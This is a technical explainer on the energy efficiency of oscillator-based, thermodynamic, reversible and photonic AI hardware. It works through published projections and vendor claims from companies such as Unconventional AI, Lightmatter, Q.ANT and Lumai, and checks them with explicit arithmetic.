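Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, as an angle, and dθᵢ/dt is how fast it advances. The natural frequency ωᵢ is how fast the oscillator would run alone. The coupling Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i, and Σⱼ adds up the pulls from all the others. If j is slightly ahead of i, a positive coupling speeds i up and a negative one slows it down. Training such a network means adjusting the couplings and sometimes the natural frequencies.

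For two oscillators that pull on each other with equal strength K, subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap between their phases, δ = θ₂ − θ₁:

dδ/dt = (ω₂ − ω₁) − 2K sin δ

If their natural frequencies are equal, the gap shrinks to zero when K is positive and grows to half a cycle when K is negative. If the frequencies differ by more than twice the coupling strength, the right-hand side never reaches zero, so the oscillators keep drifting past each other.

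### Why the network settles

With thousands of oscillators, many of the pulls conflict. The network as a whole still moves in a definite direction if every coupling is symmetric, so that Kᵢⱼ = Kⱼᵢ, and all the natural frequencies are the same. Phases can then be counted relative to the shared rhythm, and ω drops out of the equation. The following quantity describes how badly the phases fit the couplings:

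E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Physicists call E an energy, but it doesn't measure the electricity the chip uses. Two oscillators with a positive coupling lower E most when their phases match, and two with a negative coupling lower it most when their phases are half a cycle apart.

Each pair appears twice in the sum, once with Kᵢⱼ and once with Kⱼᵢ. When the two are equal, they cancel the ½, and the slope of E with respect to θᵢ is exactly the Kuramoto equation with its sign reversed:

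dθᵢ/dt = −∂E/∂θᵢ

dE/dt = −Σᵢ (dθᵢ/dt)² ≤ 0

The second line follows from the first by the chain rule. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so E falls until the phases stop moving. The circuit settles at a low value of E, though perhaps not the lowest, without calculating any slopes. If two oscillators pull on each other with different strengths, no single E accounts for both pulls, and the network may never come to rest.

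### Reading the answer

In an optimisation problem, each oscillator represents a choice between two options, with a phase near zero for one and near half a cycle for the other. One standard problem, max-cut, is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each link becomes a negative coupling, which pushes the oscillators for the two nodes it joins toward opposite phases.

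For example, the oscillators for three nodes that all link to one another cannot all be half a cycle apart, so they settle a third of a cycle apart, which assigns none of them to a group. Designers therefore add a signal at twice the oscillators' frequency, which pulls every phase toward zero or half a cycle.

The strength of that signal is hard to choose. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, a review by Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), works through a small network with conflicting links. No valid answer is stable when the signal is weak, and every possible answer is stable when it is strong, including the bad ones. No setting makes only the best answers stable, so a machine may have to run many times. In the scheme that StatNano (2023) describes, a checker disturbs the solution, runs the oscillators again and compares the results. A fair energy figure has to include all those runs.

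An image generator built from oscillators runs them for a fixed time. In most designs, a small neural network called the decoder then turns their phases into pixels. Different starting phases give different images.

### Un-0 and the 1,000-fold goal

Unconventional AI released Un-0, its simulated image generator, on 25 June 2026. The model generates images of 64 by 64 pixels and reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 6.74 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FID compares the average and spread of the features that an image-recognition network detects in real and generated images. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same average and spread would score zero.

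The company says this quality matches that of leading image generators when they first appeared. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* mentions Google's BigGAN and OpenAI's iDDPM, both now several years old, and reports that the developers treat the scores as reference points rather than strictly identical measurements. Un-0 is still good evidence that simulated oscillators and a decoder can learn a much harder task than drawing handwritten digits.

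Un-0 was simulated on conventional chips, so it cannot show how much electricity an oscillator chip would use. It therefore doesn't support Unconventional AI's claim that Un-0 "validates" that AI can run more efficiently on physical hardware, and the 1,000-fold saving is still only a goal.

The Next Web reported that the company had no chip when Un-0 came out and gave no date for one. Reuters' *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* reported on 26 October that the company had since developed its first test chip and nearly finished a second. It had originally allowed three years for research and five for a product, and its founder, Naveen Rao, credits AI tools with the faster pace. No measurements of either chip's energy use have been published.

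### The decoder uses most of the energy

*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed projection for an image generator. The team trained two systems on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. One has 4,096 Kuramoto oscillators, and the other is an Ising machine with 4,096 "spins", voltages that settle between two limits without oscillating. Both descend an energy function. On a standardised version of FID, the oscillators scored 5.37 and the spins 6.40, compared with 8.86 reported for Un-0 at the same size.

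Un-0 needs different couplings for each class of image, and rewriting couplings on a real chip takes energy and may require recalibration. Sun and colleagues avoid this by keeping the couplings fixed and selecting the class with one extra input per node.

To estimate the energy, they simulated the transistors and wiring of a 64-spin circuit. It used 0.216 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) to generate a handwritten digit. They then scaled the result up to 4,096 spins:

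1.37 watts × 80.8 nanoseconds = 110.6 nanojoules per image

That figure applies if each spin has about as many couplings as in the small circuit. If every spin were connected to every other, as in the trained models, the core would draw 8 watts but settle sooner, using 81 nanojoules in total, compared with a projected 84 for the oscillator version.

The core's output is not yet an image. For the spin system, the decoder needs 86 million multiply-accumulates, or 172 million operations. The researchers assumed that it would run on an in-memory computing chip, with an efficiency that other engineers had reported for a fabricated one:

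172 million operations ÷ 29.94 trillion operations per joule = 5.74 microjoules

Together, the core and decoder would use about 5.9 microjoules. The core accounts for 1.9% of that, so even a core that used no energy would barely change the total. If the decoder runs on a GPU, the total rises to millijoules and the core's share falls to about 0.01% or less. Further savings would have to come from the decoder, which does ordinary arithmetic.

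The core still contributes enough to justify its 2% share. Removing the spins and training the decoder alone worsened the average FID from 6.5 to 18.2. The oscillator system depends less on its core, perhaps because its decoder has four times as many parameters. That decoder scored 10.1 alone and 5.4 with trained oscillators. With randomly coupled oscillators it scored 10.0, so the benefit came almost entirely from training the couplings.

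A digital chip could also do the core's work, but it would use more energy. Simulating one time step of 4,096 fully connected spins takes about 17 million multiply-accumulates, so five steps would need about as much arithmetic as the decoder. Wang and Achour (2026), in *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, used 80 steps to simulate a similar network. With 80 steps, an all-digital version of the model on the same in-memory hardware would use about 17 times as much energy as the decoder alone. By this rough estimate, the analogue core could reduce the whole model's energy use about 16-fold, rather than 1,000-fold.

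### Why the projections disagree

Wang and Achour project 23 microjoules per image for an oscillator chip that generates greyscale images of handwritten digits or clothing. That is about 200 times the energy of Sun and colleagues' core, for an easier task. The two designs would draw similar power, 2.3 and 1.4 watts respectively. Most of the difference comes from the running time, which is 10 microseconds for Wang and Achour's chip and 0.08 microseconds for Sun and colleagues' core.

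The 23-microjoule estimate is better grounded because it starts from a working chip. That chip, made in a 28-nanometre process, has 1,440 oscillators and draws 460 milliwatts. Each oscillator uses about 113 microwatts and each coupling about 23 microwatts. Wang and Achour applied those figures to 3,136 oscillators with 24 couplings each, added 10% to the couplings' power for extra wiring, and assumed 1,000 cycles per image at 100 million cycles per second.

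*Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (King, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same power figures but estimates that classifying a handwritten digit would take only 66 nanojoules. The estimate is lower partly because the network is smaller, with 400 oscillators and 16,000 couplings, and partly because it assumes only 16 cycles.

| Projection | Task | Microjoules per result | What the figure counts |
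|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Classify a digit | 0.066 | Oscillators, couplings, converters |
| Sun and colleagues, core | Generate a small colour image | 0.11 | Spins and couplings |
| Sun and colleagues, in-memory decoder | Generate a small colour image | 5.9 | Core and decoder |
| Sun and colleagues, GPU decoder | Generate a small colour image | Thousands | Core and decoder |
| Wang and Achour | Generate a small grey image | 23 | Oscillators and couplings |

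Whether oscillators save energy can depend on how many cycles they need. King and colleagues estimate that their oscillators would use 0.066 microjoules, compared with 852 for a neural network on an Nvidia P100, a GPU from 2016. They also list 3.15 microjoules for a reprogrammable digital chip and 2.5 for the first version of Intel's Loihi, both somewhat less accurate. If the oscillators needed 1,000 cycles, they would use about 4.1 microjoules, more than either chip. But a classifier may well settle faster than an image generator, and one optimisation chip with 1,968 oscillators found solutions within 50 cycles. King and colleagues call their estimates very coarse and say that someone must build and measure prototypes.

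The couplings also use more energy than the projections suggest. On the 28-nanometre chip, a coupling uses 0.23 picojoules per cycle, about the same as the 0.22 picojoules that Nvidia's B200 GPU is rated to use for a 4-bit multiply-accumulate. The oscillators save energy only if each cycle of a coupling replaces several of these calculations.

Simulating Wang and Achour's network on a GPU provides a check on this. The network has about 75,000 couplings, and a simulation needs two multiply-accumulates per coupling at each of 80 steps, or 12 million in total. At the B200's 16-bit rating, that would take 11 microjoules, half the energy projected for the oscillator chip. A GPU would not reach its rating on such a small network, and a fivefold shortfall, like the one in Meta's training run, would raise the figure to about 50 microjoules. The projected chip and a current GPU would therefore use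 similar amounts of energy to run the same oscillators. Wang and Achour's reported hundredfold saving comes from comparing the chip with different digital image generators, which use an estimated 7 to 79 millijoules per image. A newer manufacturing process would reduce the oscillators' energy use.

Sun and colleagues' design would use far less energy because its couplings are resistors that carry tiny currents for a very short time. When fully connected, it would use about 0.005 picojoules per coupling for the whole run, roughly a fiftieth of what each coupling in the 28-nanometre chip uses in one cycle. If a real chip achieved that, its core would use much less energy than a GPU.

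Fitting the couplings onto a chip may be harder than powering them. Wang and Achour cite two chips of 1.44 square millimetres, both made in the same 65-nanometre process. One held 560 oscillators linked to their neighbours, while the other linked every oscillator to every other and held 30. A fully connected network of 4,096 oscillators needs 8.4 million couplings. At the second chip's coupling density, it would cover about 28,000 square millimetres, more than 30 times the area of an H100. Resistive couplings might take less space, and Sun and colleagues suggest sparser networks as a next step.

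With the couplings that engineers have measured, full connection would also raise Wang and Achour's energy estimate from 23 microjoules to 2.5 millijoules. Using 8-bit couplings instead of 4-bit ones would multiply that by another 16, to 40 millijoules, which is within the range they give for digital generators.

### What fixed physics can express

An ordinary neural network can be given more layers until it is flexible enough for the task, but an oscillator network always follows the same equation, and adding oscillators does not change how each pair interacts. Wang and Achour found that this restriction matters a lot when the oscillators generate the image without a decoder.

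In the simulations, a plain Kuramoto network scored an FID of 289 on handwritten digits, which is very poor. Adding the signal at twice the oscillators' frequency reduced that to 27.6, but only together with several other changes. The couplings switched between four sets of values during each run, and with a single set the FID was 62.7. It was 43.0 without extra oscillators that do not represent pixels, and 38.4 when the coupling between two oscillators had to be the same in both directions.

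Each change adds hardware. Switching the couplings requires memory beside each one. Letting the two directions differ requires twice as many couplings and also removes the guarantee that the network descends an energy function. Couplings with 4-bit precision worked as well as full-precision ones, but quality fell sharply at 2 bits.

Training also had to change, because the oscillators could not follow a prescribed path from random noise to a finished picture, as many image generators learn to do. Wang and Achour trained a second network to evaluate only the final image, so the oscillators could take any path to it.

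A decoder avoids many of these difficulties, which is probably why the Un-0 and Sun et al. systems can produce colour images. But ordinary arithmetic then uses most of the energy.

King and colleagues tried a different mixture, connecting many small physical networks with a few digital steps. Their best simulated system used units with an S-shaped response curve and classified 86.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 64% for a single large network of the same units. Its accuracy rose to 92.2% after pretraining on other images and learning from a larger model. The system has 4.3 million parameters, while ResNet-20, a conventional network from the 2010s, reaches 91.3% with 270,000.

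Only about 0.05% of the mixture's operations have to be digital, so the researchers calculate that a physical version could cut energy use by a factor of at most 2,200. This limit assumes that the physical parts use no energy and that every digital operation uses the same amount. It also ignores the energy needed to convert between analogue and digital signals, so a real saving would be much smaller.

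### What working chips have shown

Engineers have measured oscillator hardware mainly on optimisation problems. A University of Minnesota chip with 48 oscillators, each connected to all the others, drew 16 milliwatts on sparsely linked problems and 105 milliwatts on the most densely linked, according to StatNano. Its successor, COBI, has a 45-spin core that draws about 10 milliwatts, according to a presentation at the chip-design symposium ISPD. The paper *COBI* reports that the chip solved representative problems using much less time and energy than highly optimised software and quantum annealers, which use quantum effects to solve optimisation problems.

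These are real measurements, but neither comparison is with the strongest alternative. A quantum annealer works at about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero and needs a large refrigerator. Software on a general-purpose processor has the overhead described in earlier sections, and a digital chip designed for the same problem would avoid much of it. Ordinary software can usually solve problems with 45 or 48 variables exactly. Larger problems have to be split up, and some of the work then falls to a conventional processor, which the COBI chip has beside its oscillators.

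Larger chips connect only some pairs of oscillators. The University of Virginia describes one with 600 oscillators and about 30,000 adjustable couplings, a sixth of the number needed to connect every pair. It draws less than 25 milliwatts, and the university claims a 100-fold improvement over conventional digital computing at the same accuracy. The size of such a gain depends on the digital program and processor used for comparison.

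In their review, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti cite benchmarks in which oscillator machines made with standard transistors outperformed simulated annealing, a classic algorithm that tries random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. They add that nobody has proved how good the machines' answers will be. A machine may settle into a stable pattern that isn't the best solution, or be unable to settle on the best solution because it isn't stable. They also suggest that analogue machines escape some of the theoretical limits on digital ones, but their own example of a small network that settles on bad answers gives little reason to expect that.

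Success at optimisation would not carry over directly to language models, which spend most of their time multiplying by fixed parameters. However, the review describes how synchronising oscillators could perform attention, the step in which a transformer compares a token with the ones before it. This work is only mathematical so far, and no one has measured the energy use of a chip that works this way.

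A trained network needs a separate adjustable coupling for each pair of oscillators, and providing this is much harder than synchronising them all. Leong (2026) reports in *105,000 Synced Nano-Oscillators Offer Blazing-Fast Silicon Transistor Alternative* that physicists synchronised more than 105,000 magnetic oscillators in 45 nanoseconds, so the number of oscillators is not the main obstacle.

### Do the circuits need to oscillate?

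The 2018 survey *Perspectives of Using Oscillators for Computing and Signal Processing* found "very few clear-cut arguments" for using oscillators instead of other analogue circuits. Oscillators dissipate power as long as they run, and switching them on and off can also use a lot of energy. The survey predicted that oscillators made from standard transistors would be at best modestly better than digital circuits on power, and that the connections would be the bottleneck. The measured couplings on the 28-nanometre chip support both predictions.

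The survey called for direct comparisons between oscillators and circuits that compute with steady voltages, and Sun and colleagues have since made one in simulation. When fully connected, their oscillators would use 84 nanojoules per image, almost the same as the 81 nanojoules for their non-oscillating spins. The oscillators produced slightly better images, but their decoder had four times as many parameters. Most of the projected saving therefore comes from letting an analogue circuit settle, whether or not it oscillates.

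Output quality is a better argument for oscillators, though the evidence is mixed. In Wang and Achour's tests on digits, the best oscillator network had an FID of 27.6 (lower is better), compared with 90.7 for the best non-oscillating circuit. In King and colleagues' classification tests, a non-oscillating system was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the Kuramoto oscillator network.

New kinds of oscillator might change how much energy this hardware could save. The survey discusses magnetic, mechanical and superconducting ones, some of which use very little energy per cycle. But magnetic and mechanical signals lose much of their energy when converted to electrical ones, and superconducting circuits need cooling.

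### Noise, resonance and recycled charge

Thermodynamic chips use random thermal motion, which ordinary chips spend energy to suppress. Many generative models need a steady supply of random numbers, and a noisy circuit can provide them using very little energy. Fortune (2026) reported that the startup Normal Computing had finished designing a prototype and sent it for manufacture. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, says that the resulting chip, CN101, works. That is an achievement for such an unusual design, but it does not show that the chip saves energy on an AI task.

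The quality of thermodynamic models also still needs to improve. Wang and Achour trained one with about as many parameters as their oscillator network, and it scored an FID of 108 on handwritten digits, compared with 27.6 for the oscillator network (lower is better). They were testing a rival to their own design, though they used the rival developers' code.

The strongest measured result for resonate-and-fire neurons is still the 1,500-fold saving on Loihi 2, though part of that saving probably came from the method of calculation.

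Reversible logic, as in Vaire Computing's chips, recovers charge by changing the supply voltage gradually. This reduces the energy lost in charging and discharging a wire to roughly:

2 × resistance × capacitance ÷ ramp time

as a fraction of the original. Doubling the ramp time halves the loss, but it also slows the chip down, so the same amount of work needs more chips.

TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* reports that Vaire's leaders describe Ice River, with its energy saving of about 30%, as a proof of concept. The article says it is unlikely to persuade operators of large data centres to invest. An experimental chip made in an old 130-nanometre process has applied the same principle to a neural network. It sorted tiny black-and-white images into four classes and used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional circuit. This saving is far smaller than those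 projected for oscillators, but it was measured on a working neural network.

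## How much energy do photonic processors save?

The best-documented photonic processor uses about 1.7 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's H100 GPU, according to published figures. The company Lightmatter described the processor in *Nature* in April 2025. Simulations suggest that processors with larger optical matrices could use far less energy than current GPUs. The companies Q.ANT and Lumai advertise tenfold or greater savings, but their announcements lack the details needed to check these claims.

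### How light multiplies

Light can do both steps of a neural network's weighted sums, multiplying each input by its parameter and adding up the products.

In the simplest method, the brightness of a beam represents an input, and a filter that lets through part of the light represents a parameter. Suppose two beams have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.5, and their filters let through 50% and 20% of the light. The beams leave the filters with brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.1. If both land on the same detector, it produces a current proportional to 0.5, the weighted sum. A second detector collects the light for negative parameters, and a circuit subtracts its current from the first detector's. To multiply by a whole matrix, the chip splits each beam into copies and gives each output its own row of filters.

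Other chips use interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer mixes two light waves, delays one of the resulting waves slightly and mixes them again, so that they partly reinforce and partly cancel each other. If the incoming waves have heights a and b, the outgoing ones are:

first output = a cos θ − b sin θ

second output = a sin θ + b cos θ

The delay sets the angle θ, so each interferometer multiplies two inputs by a 2-by-2 matrix. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a longer list of inputs by a larger matrix.

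Both methods can use little energy because the light does the arithmetic just by travelling through the chip. A digital chip charges and discharges wires for every multiplication. An optical chip uses most of its energy where signals enter and leave, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, it can perform all 10,000 multiply-accumulates for a 100-by-100 matrix at once, which spreads that energy over many operations.

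### What the conversions cost

We can estimate the energy at the edges from component figures collected by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues. The figures include a converter's energy per step, and an 8-bit number has 256 steps. The table shows the resulting energy in picojoules for one input and one output.

| Component | At 1 billion values per second | At 10 billion values per second |
|---|---|---|
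| Digital-to-analogue converter | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Amplifier behind the detector | 30 | 3 |
| Analogue-to-digital converter | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| Total | 38 | 20 |

The amplifier draws about 30 milliwatts at either speed, so it uses less energy per value in a faster processor. These figures are uncertain. *Green Light* (2026), a simulation study of photonic accelerators for small devices, assumes the amplifier draws only 3 milliwatts.

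An N-by-N matrix performs 2N² operations each time it handles N inputs and N outputs. The electronics therefore use:

energy per operation = energy per input and output ÷ 2N

At 10 billion values per second, that comes to 1 picojoule per operation for a 10-by-10 matrix, 0.1 for a 100-by-100 matrix and 0.01 for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. The researchers designed their photonic processors to be about as accurate as a digital chip with 4-bit parameters, so they can be compared with Nvidia's B200, which is rated at 0.11 picojoules per 4-bit operation. The electronics alone use at least that much energy per operation until the matrix is larger than about 100 by 100.

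Larger matrices reduce the energy per operation only for components whose energy use grows with the number of inputs and outputs. Holding the parameters in place can also take power. A small heater that tunes one microring draws about 2 milliwatts. Each ring performs two operations per cycle, so at 10 billion cycles per second its heater adds 0.1 picojoules per operation, however large the matrix is. At a tenth of that speed, it adds 1 picojoule. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that the heaters for interferometers draw 25 milliwatts each, so they hope to use materials that keep their setting without power.

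Running microrings faster also requires more optical bandwidth, because each input needs its own wavelength and a faster signal takes up a wider band of wavelengths. By the researchers' formula, 100 inputs at 10 billion values per second would need 10 terahertz of bandwidth, but the usual band for optical communication spans only 4 terahertz.

Larger matrices also need more laser power, because less of the light reaches each detector. In a 100-by-100 mesh, a beam may pass through 101 interferometers. If each one absorbs or scatters 5% of the light, only about 0.5% is left, and the mesh still has to divide that among the outputs. In another design, the photonic crossbar, each output of a 100-by-100 array receives one ten-thousandth of each input's light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that crossbars could reach only 0.4 TOPS/W, compared with 10 for interferometer meshes. A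 laser mounted on a silicon chip also turns only about 9% of its electricity into light.

Photonic processors need much more energy to compute with more precise numbers. According to Zhu and colleagues, each extra bit doubles both the energy of a converter and the laser power. Going from 8 to 16 bits would therefore multiply the converters' energy by 256, whereas a digital multiplier would need only about four times as much. Photonic processors benefit from the trend towards 4-bit numbers in AI, but so do the digital chips they compete with.

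### What simulations promise

The most optimistic projections assume very large matrices. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) considers a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 4- to 5-bit numbers. If reading an input from memory and storing an output take 0.1 picojoules each, together they add 0.00005 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, because 4,096 multiply-accumulates share that energy.

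*Optical Transformers* (2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. The researchers ran some transformer operations on a small optical prototype and estimated the energy needs of full-size models by simulation. They found that the optical energy per multiply-accumulate is inversely proportional to a model's width, and concluded that good, large-scale optical hardware might run the largest transformers of the time on a hundredth of the energy. They also projected an 8,000-fold saving for models with a quadrillion parameters, about 600 times as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro has.

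Simulations of smaller processors show much smaller savings. Zhu and colleagues modelled three designs at equal size and precision, including their converters, lasers and memory. Each had eight 8-by-8 cores, used 12 wavelengths and ran at 5 billion cycles per second. The best design was more energy-efficient than a B200. However, this compares a simulated chip with the rating of a real one, and nobody has had to manufacture the simulated chip or keep it at a steady temperature. The other two designs, an interferometer mesh and a bank of microrings, had much larger overheads. The digital-to-analogue converters and modulators used the most energy.

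Attention, the step in a language model that compares each token with earlier ones, is also difficult for photonic processors. Most layers multiply changing inputs by fixed parameters, but attention multiplies two sets of numbers that both depend on the text. An interferometer mesh is too slow for this because a computer must calculate the delay for every interferometer before the mesh can use a new matrix. Zhu and colleagues put that calculation at about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12-by-12 matrix on an ordinary processor, long enough for the optical part to finish millions of multiplications.

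Microrings have trouble with attention because the brightness of light cannot be negative, so the processor may have to split one multiplication into four when both factors can have either sign. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes avoiding this by sending both sets of numbers through the same interferometer. The design's projected efficiency is 9.52 TOPS/W for ordinary layers, whose parameters are fixed, and 4.60 TOPS/W for attention, where both factors change. Attention would therefore still use about twice as much energy per operation.

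### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's processor has four optical cores, each of which multiplies by a 128-by-128 matrix. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, according to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*. Dividing the speed by the total power gives:

65.5 trillion operations per second ÷ 79.6 watts = 0.82 TOPS/W

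The photonic processor uses about 1.2 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.71 for an H100 and 0.44 for a B200 at 16 bits. That is 1.7 times as much energy as the H100 and 2.7 times as much as the B200.

The figure of 65.5 trillion operations per second is probably a top speed, like the GPU ratings. Four 128-by-128 matrices perform 131,072 operations per cycle, so the figure exactly matches 500 million cycles per second with every part of every matrix in use. A small model or an awkwardly shaped layer would leave some of the processor idle.

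The efficiency could be even lower if the 78 watts exclude the electricity lost in the laser. A laser that is 9% efficient needs 18 watts of electricity to produce 1.6 watts of light, which would reduce the processor's efficiency to 0.68 TOPS/W. The processor also needs a host computer, and Lightmatter's servers have two Intel Xeon processors for up to eight photonic ones. However, the chips that control the light use 12-nanometre transistors, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review of the field. These are older than the transistors in the GPUs, so a version with newer transistors should use less energy.

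Lightmatter's 16-bit arithmetic is somewhat less precise than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, where every number has its own scale. Lightmatter groups numbers into blocks and scales each block by its largest value, so the analogue part only has to handle a limited range. It then amplifies the result before conversion, which lets a low-resolution converter pick up small differences.

Even so, they worked well enough for the processor to run several existing neural networks without retraining. It classified images with ResNet, played Atari games and judged film reviews with BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also describes a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. Running such varied networks accurately is a considerable advance for photonic computing. But these models are far smaller than current language models, and the published power figure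 does not show how much energy the processor used on any of these tasks.

Sources also disagree about how much of the arithmetic the light does. Lightmatter says that interference computes the result with "no electrons moving". Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues say instead that light distributes the inputs across the chip, while electronic circuits apply the parameters and add up the products. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* likewise describes the inputs as optical and the addition as electronic. If these descriptions are right, the processor's efficiency is weak evidence about designs that do the multiplication in light.

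Lightmatter's website now lists an efficiency of "262T Ops/Watt", about 320 times the result above, without explanation. The published processor cannot have reached this, because at 65.5 trillion operations per second it would have had to run on 0.25 watts, less than a sixth of the power in its light alone. Since 262 is four times 65.5, the number may be a speed, perhaps for four processors, mislabelled as an efficiency. A table in the 2025 review has a similar error. It lists the processor at 65.5 TOPS/W, although the review's text gives 65.5 trillion operations per second at 78 watts.

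Analogue computing without light has been more energy-efficient so far. In the comparison by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, IBM's Hermes chip reaches 9.76 TOPS/W, 12 times the efficiency of Lightmatter's processor. Hermes stores parameters in a material whose electrical resistance can be changed, and multiplies by passing a current through it. It also needs converters at its inputs and outputs, but it has no lasers or modulators.

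### Processors built for speed

In the same issue of *Nature*, Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* that PACE, a photonic processor from Lightelligence, completes a cycle of calculation in as little as 3 nanoseconds. This short delay is their main result, and it matters when each step of a calculation has to wait for the one before.

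PACE multiplies a list of 64 inputs by a 64-by-64 matrix, compares each result with a threshold and feeds the answers back in until they stop changing. This process can solve the same kind of optimisation problem as oscillator chips. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports that PACE solves such a problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems. But each cycle takes 3 nanoseconds, which would allow less than two cycles in that time, so 5 nanoseconds is presumably the time for one step.

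PACE's efficiency of 2.38 TOPS/W, including the laser, is almost three times that of Lightmatter's processor, but its operations are much easier than multiplying two 8- or 16-bit numbers. Each of its inputs is either 0 or 1, so a multiplication only keeps or drops a parameter. A newer version, PACE2, accepts 4-bit inputs. Lightelligence lists its peak speed as 32 trillion operations per second in the optical part and another 32 trillion in an ordinary electronic part. An energy measurement of PACE2 would have to separate the two parts to show how much the light saves.

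Microsoft has built an analogue optical computer to solve optimisation problems and run AI models. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues give the growing energy demand of digital computing as a reason for the work.

### Q.ANT's 30-fold claim

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, sells photonic processors on cards that plug into ordinary servers. Q.ANT (2026) advertises "up to 30x higher energy efficiency" per application. The trade publication All About Circuits traces the figure to the company's own tests against a conventional GPU, on tasks such as labelling the parts of an image. Intelligent CIO Europe's *Q.ANT deploys second-generation photonic processors at Supercomputing Center LRZ* gives a larger figure of up to 90 times lower power consumption per workload.

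The processor's specifications make these claims hard to believe for ordinary AI work. In its June data sheet, Q.ANT (2026) lists a speed of 8 billion operations per second and a power consumption of 150 watts:

150 watts ÷ 8 billion operations per second ≈ 19,000 picojoules per operation

Based on its rating, a B200 uses about 42,000 times less energy per operation than Q.ANT's processor. For Q.ANT's processor to be 30 times as efficient as the B200, each of its operations would have to replace about 1.3 million B200 operations.

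Q.ANT's explanation (2025) is that each of its operations does more, because the processor computes nonlinear functions directly in light, while a digital chip needs many additions and multiplications to approximate one. That could well save dozens of operations, or perhaps hundreds for a complicated function, but a million seems implausible. A GPU can also run far below its rating on a small task, which would favor Q.ANT in a comparison but wouldn't make its processor suitable for large models.

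Tests at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich have not established how much energy photonic processors save. Benchmarks published in March compared Q.ANT's second-generation processor with its first, and the centre's chairman, Dieter Kranzlmüller, told Photonics Online (2026) that the deployment showed the progress between them. That comparison provides little evidence about savings over a GPU.

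According to Peddie in *Remember optical computing?*, Kranzlmüller has also compared Q.ANT's hardware with Nvidia's. He reported that it had roughly 50 times the performance when multiplying a matrix by a vector and drew 30 watts instead of 700 to 1,000. The 30 watts match the data sheet that Q.ANT (2024) published for its first generation, whereas its second generation draws 150 watts. The reported speed is even harder to reconcile with the specifications, since Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 280,000 times as many operations per second as Q.ANT's current processor. A very small matrix might explain the result, because a GPU can take longer to start such a task than to carry it out.

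Q.ANT's founder, Michael Förtsch, does not promote the processor for language models and acknowledges that a return on investment is still hard to achieve there. Better evidence on other tasks may come from Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). KIT (2026) announced in August that its researchers would test how to divide calculations between Q.ANT's hardware and other types of hardware, and make their results public.

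### Lumai's language-model server

Lumai, a spin-off from research at the University of Oxford, is targeting language models. Its Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, according to Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026). The company claims the server uses up to 90% less energy than conventional hardware, but doesn't give its power draw, its speed in tokens per second or the system it was compared with. Lumai also doesn't say how much of the work the server's digital processor does.

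Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives a more specific figure, 100 TOPS/W, but for the next generation of servers. The B200 reaches 9 TOPS/W at 4 bits, so 100 TOPS/W would mean about 91% less energy per operation. The advertised 90% saving may therefore come from the same projection.

The target is physically plausible. Lumai sends light through open space instead of along the surface of a chip, which leaves room for matrices of up to 2,048 by 2,048. At that size and 1 billion values per second, the converters and amplifiers in the earlier table would use about 0.009 picojoules per operation, or 109 TOPS/W. That would use almost all of the target's energy budget before counting the laser, memory and digital processor, so to reach the target, Lumai would need faster or more efficient electronics than the table assumes.

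Lumai recommends its hardware for prefill, when a model reads the prompt, because the hardware can hold only a small part of a large model at once. One 2,048-by-2,048 matrix holds 4.2 million parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model fills it nearly 17,000 times. The machine has to fetch and convert every parameter it loads. A long prompt spreads the energy this takes over thousands of tokens. During decoding, loading would take far more energy than the optical multiplication saves.

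| Processor | TOPS/W | Kind of figure | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 0.82 | Reported speed over reported power | Excludes the host computer |
| Lightelligence PACE | 2.38 | Reported, with laser | Inputs are only 0 or 1 |
| Q.ANT, second generation | 0.00005 | Data sheet | One operation may do more than a digital one |
| Lumai, next generation | 100 | Target | No measurement published with it |
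| IBM Hermes, electronic | 9.76 | Reported | Shown for comparison, uses no light |

### Light instead of wires

Light may save energy sooner by carrying data between chips than by calculating. Unlike a wire, an optical link uses most of its energy converting the signal into light and back, so extra distance adds very little to the energy used. The data is already digital, so the link only has to distinguish ones from zeros and avoids the precision problems of optical arithmetic.

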